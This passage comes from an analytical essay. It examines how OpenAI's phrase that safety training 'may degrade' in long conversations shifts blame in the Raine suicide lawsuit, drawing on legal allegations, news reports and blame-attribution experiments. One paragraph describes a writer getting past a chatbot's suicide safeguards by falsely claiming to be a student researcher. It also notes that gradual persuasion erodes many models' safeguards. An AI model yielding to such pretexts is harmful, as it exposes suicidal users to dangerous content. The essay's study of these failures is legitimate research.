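The Raine family's account of the cause includes company decisions that OpenAI's passage omits. According to Gizmodo, Edelson wrote that the family expected to give a jury evidence that OpenAI's own safety team had objected to the release of GPT-4o. Citing public reporting, Matthew Raine testified that the company had compressed months of safety testing into one week to get ahead of Google. These are one side's allegations, but unlike OpenAI's phrase "may degrade", they describe specific decisions that a court can check against records.

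Edelson also attacked the form of OpenAI's response. In September 2025, after the company announced parental controls, he dismissed its measures as "vague promises and public relations" and accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of "hiding behind the company's blog", Quartz reported. Altman was more direct in an interview that Matthew Raine quoted in his testimony, saying of users who had died by suicide, "Maybe we could have said something better." The subject, "we", refers to the company, although Altman qualified the statement with "maybe".

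### From "degrade" to "bypass"

Some writers shifted responsibility towards the user when they explained OpenAI's admission. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) wrote *AI and Suicide Prevention* as a primer for a workshop run by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include technology companies, universities and civil society groups. They first define degradation much as OpenAI did, but then write that it can happen "when a user slowly convinces a model to bypass its rules". Their example is the writer Django Ellenhorn, who has described getting past a chatbot's protections while suicidal by claiming to be a student doing research.

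The person in OpenAI's 2025 example states a suicidal intention openly, without persuading the chatbot of anything, whereas Ellenhorn hid his intention and set out to defeat the safeguard. This difference could be decisive in a lawsuit, because safeguards that fail without any deception suggest a defective product, while a user who deceives the chatbot fits a defence based on misuse.

Saltz and Leibowicz do not seem to be trying to excuse the companies. They say that persuasion can cause degradation, treat excessive agreement and memory as separate problems, and note that a company's wish to keep a conversation going may conflict with safety. Laboratory tests have also shown that gradual persuasion works on many models. Safeguards can weaken with or without deliberate persuasion, but a reader who sees "degradation" used for both cases may assume that the user must have been trying to break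 them.

A report in the AI Incident Database makes a similar change in fewer words. It summarises OpenAI as acknowledging that safeguards "can be bypassed", then quotes OpenAI's original sentence, which does not describe anyone bypassing them.

The claim can also be worded so that it blames no one. Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* calls decline in long contexts a feature of all current AI models "rather than a design choice". Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects in the same article that "these technologies, they don't just happen". She points to the large differences between platforms as evidence that developers' choices matter, and says that not telling users about the decline is also a choice. The differences between models in the clinical tests support her view. She concedes, however, that there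 is little evidence that labelling a product as potentially harmful stops people from wanting to use it.

### Experiments on blame

The experiments described here show how people divide blame between a user, an AI system and a company. They suggest what effects Microsoft's or OpenAI's wording might have, but none of them tested that wording.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes five experiments in which people in the UK and the US rated each party's blame for a fictional bank theft from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, the average rating was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. Persuading people that a user misused an AI could therefore greatly affect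 how they assign blame.

In one version of the story, the developer had skipped safety tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants rated the user as significantly less responsible for causing the theft in this version, even though the user had also left the AI unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. This gives some support to critics who say that leaving out a company's decisions harms the user. But Carro and Lagnado changed the facts of the story, while a company's wording changes only how readers learn about them.

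Another of their experiments comes closer to testing how the description of an AI affects blame. They divided the AI in the story into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Participants gave the user an average blame score of 28 in this version, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI system. OpenAI's post also names separate parts of its product, the safety training and the filter, so its technical detail might reduce the blame on users. However, the two scores come from separate experiments, so differences between the participants could explain some of the gap.

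Blaming the AI itself creates a further problem, because an AI cannot pay compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the US to act as jurors in fictional cases such as a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Of the 190 participants who passed the checks in both their cases, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting data and wrote, "I also wouldn't put separate blame on Z Inc.", the company that ran it. Another gave it a smaller share, reasoning that the company was responsible for teaching it better.

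The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had started with identical answers about the manuscript went on to give different ones:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
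| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved all of the AI's share to the company. Participant B divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares, so each share grew by a factor of about 1.18 (100 ÷ 85). Participant C moved the AI's share and some of the company's to the victim and the user. Among the 97 answers that had assigned fault to the AI, 73% moved at least some of it to the victim or the user, as B and C did. Only 27% moved more to them than proportional rescaling would explain, as C did.

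The result suggests how OpenAI's wording could shift blame without accusing anyone. If "the model's safety training may degrade" leads readers to blame the model, some may later transfer part of that blame to the user. In the cases Nguyen and colleagues wrote, the user and the victim were different people. Adam Raine was both, so blame transferred to either would have fallen on him.

People may also fault a user for continuing, whatever the company writes. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants read about several situations in which an AI behaved badly, and some also criticised the human in each one. Many asked why the person had not shut the AI down or switched to another. Others blamed the programmer or developer. Entman argues that a message has more influence when it fits ideas readers already hold, so even a neutral reference to a very long session could strengthen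 the belief that the user should have stopped.

Research on chatbots' apologies has come close to testing how an explanation assigns blame. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared formulaic, empathic and explanatory apologies, and many distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when considering who was responsible for an error. The study did not establish how they would have responded if an apology had blamed the code or the company instead.

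An experiment could give randomly assigned groups the same account of a harmful exchange but different explanations for it. One group would read that the safety training had degraded, another that the company had not trained the model for long conversations, and a third that the user had continued for hours. Participants would divide the blame between the user, the model and the company, and then between only the user and the company. A fourth group would read no explanation, to measure how much people blame the user before the company has said anything.
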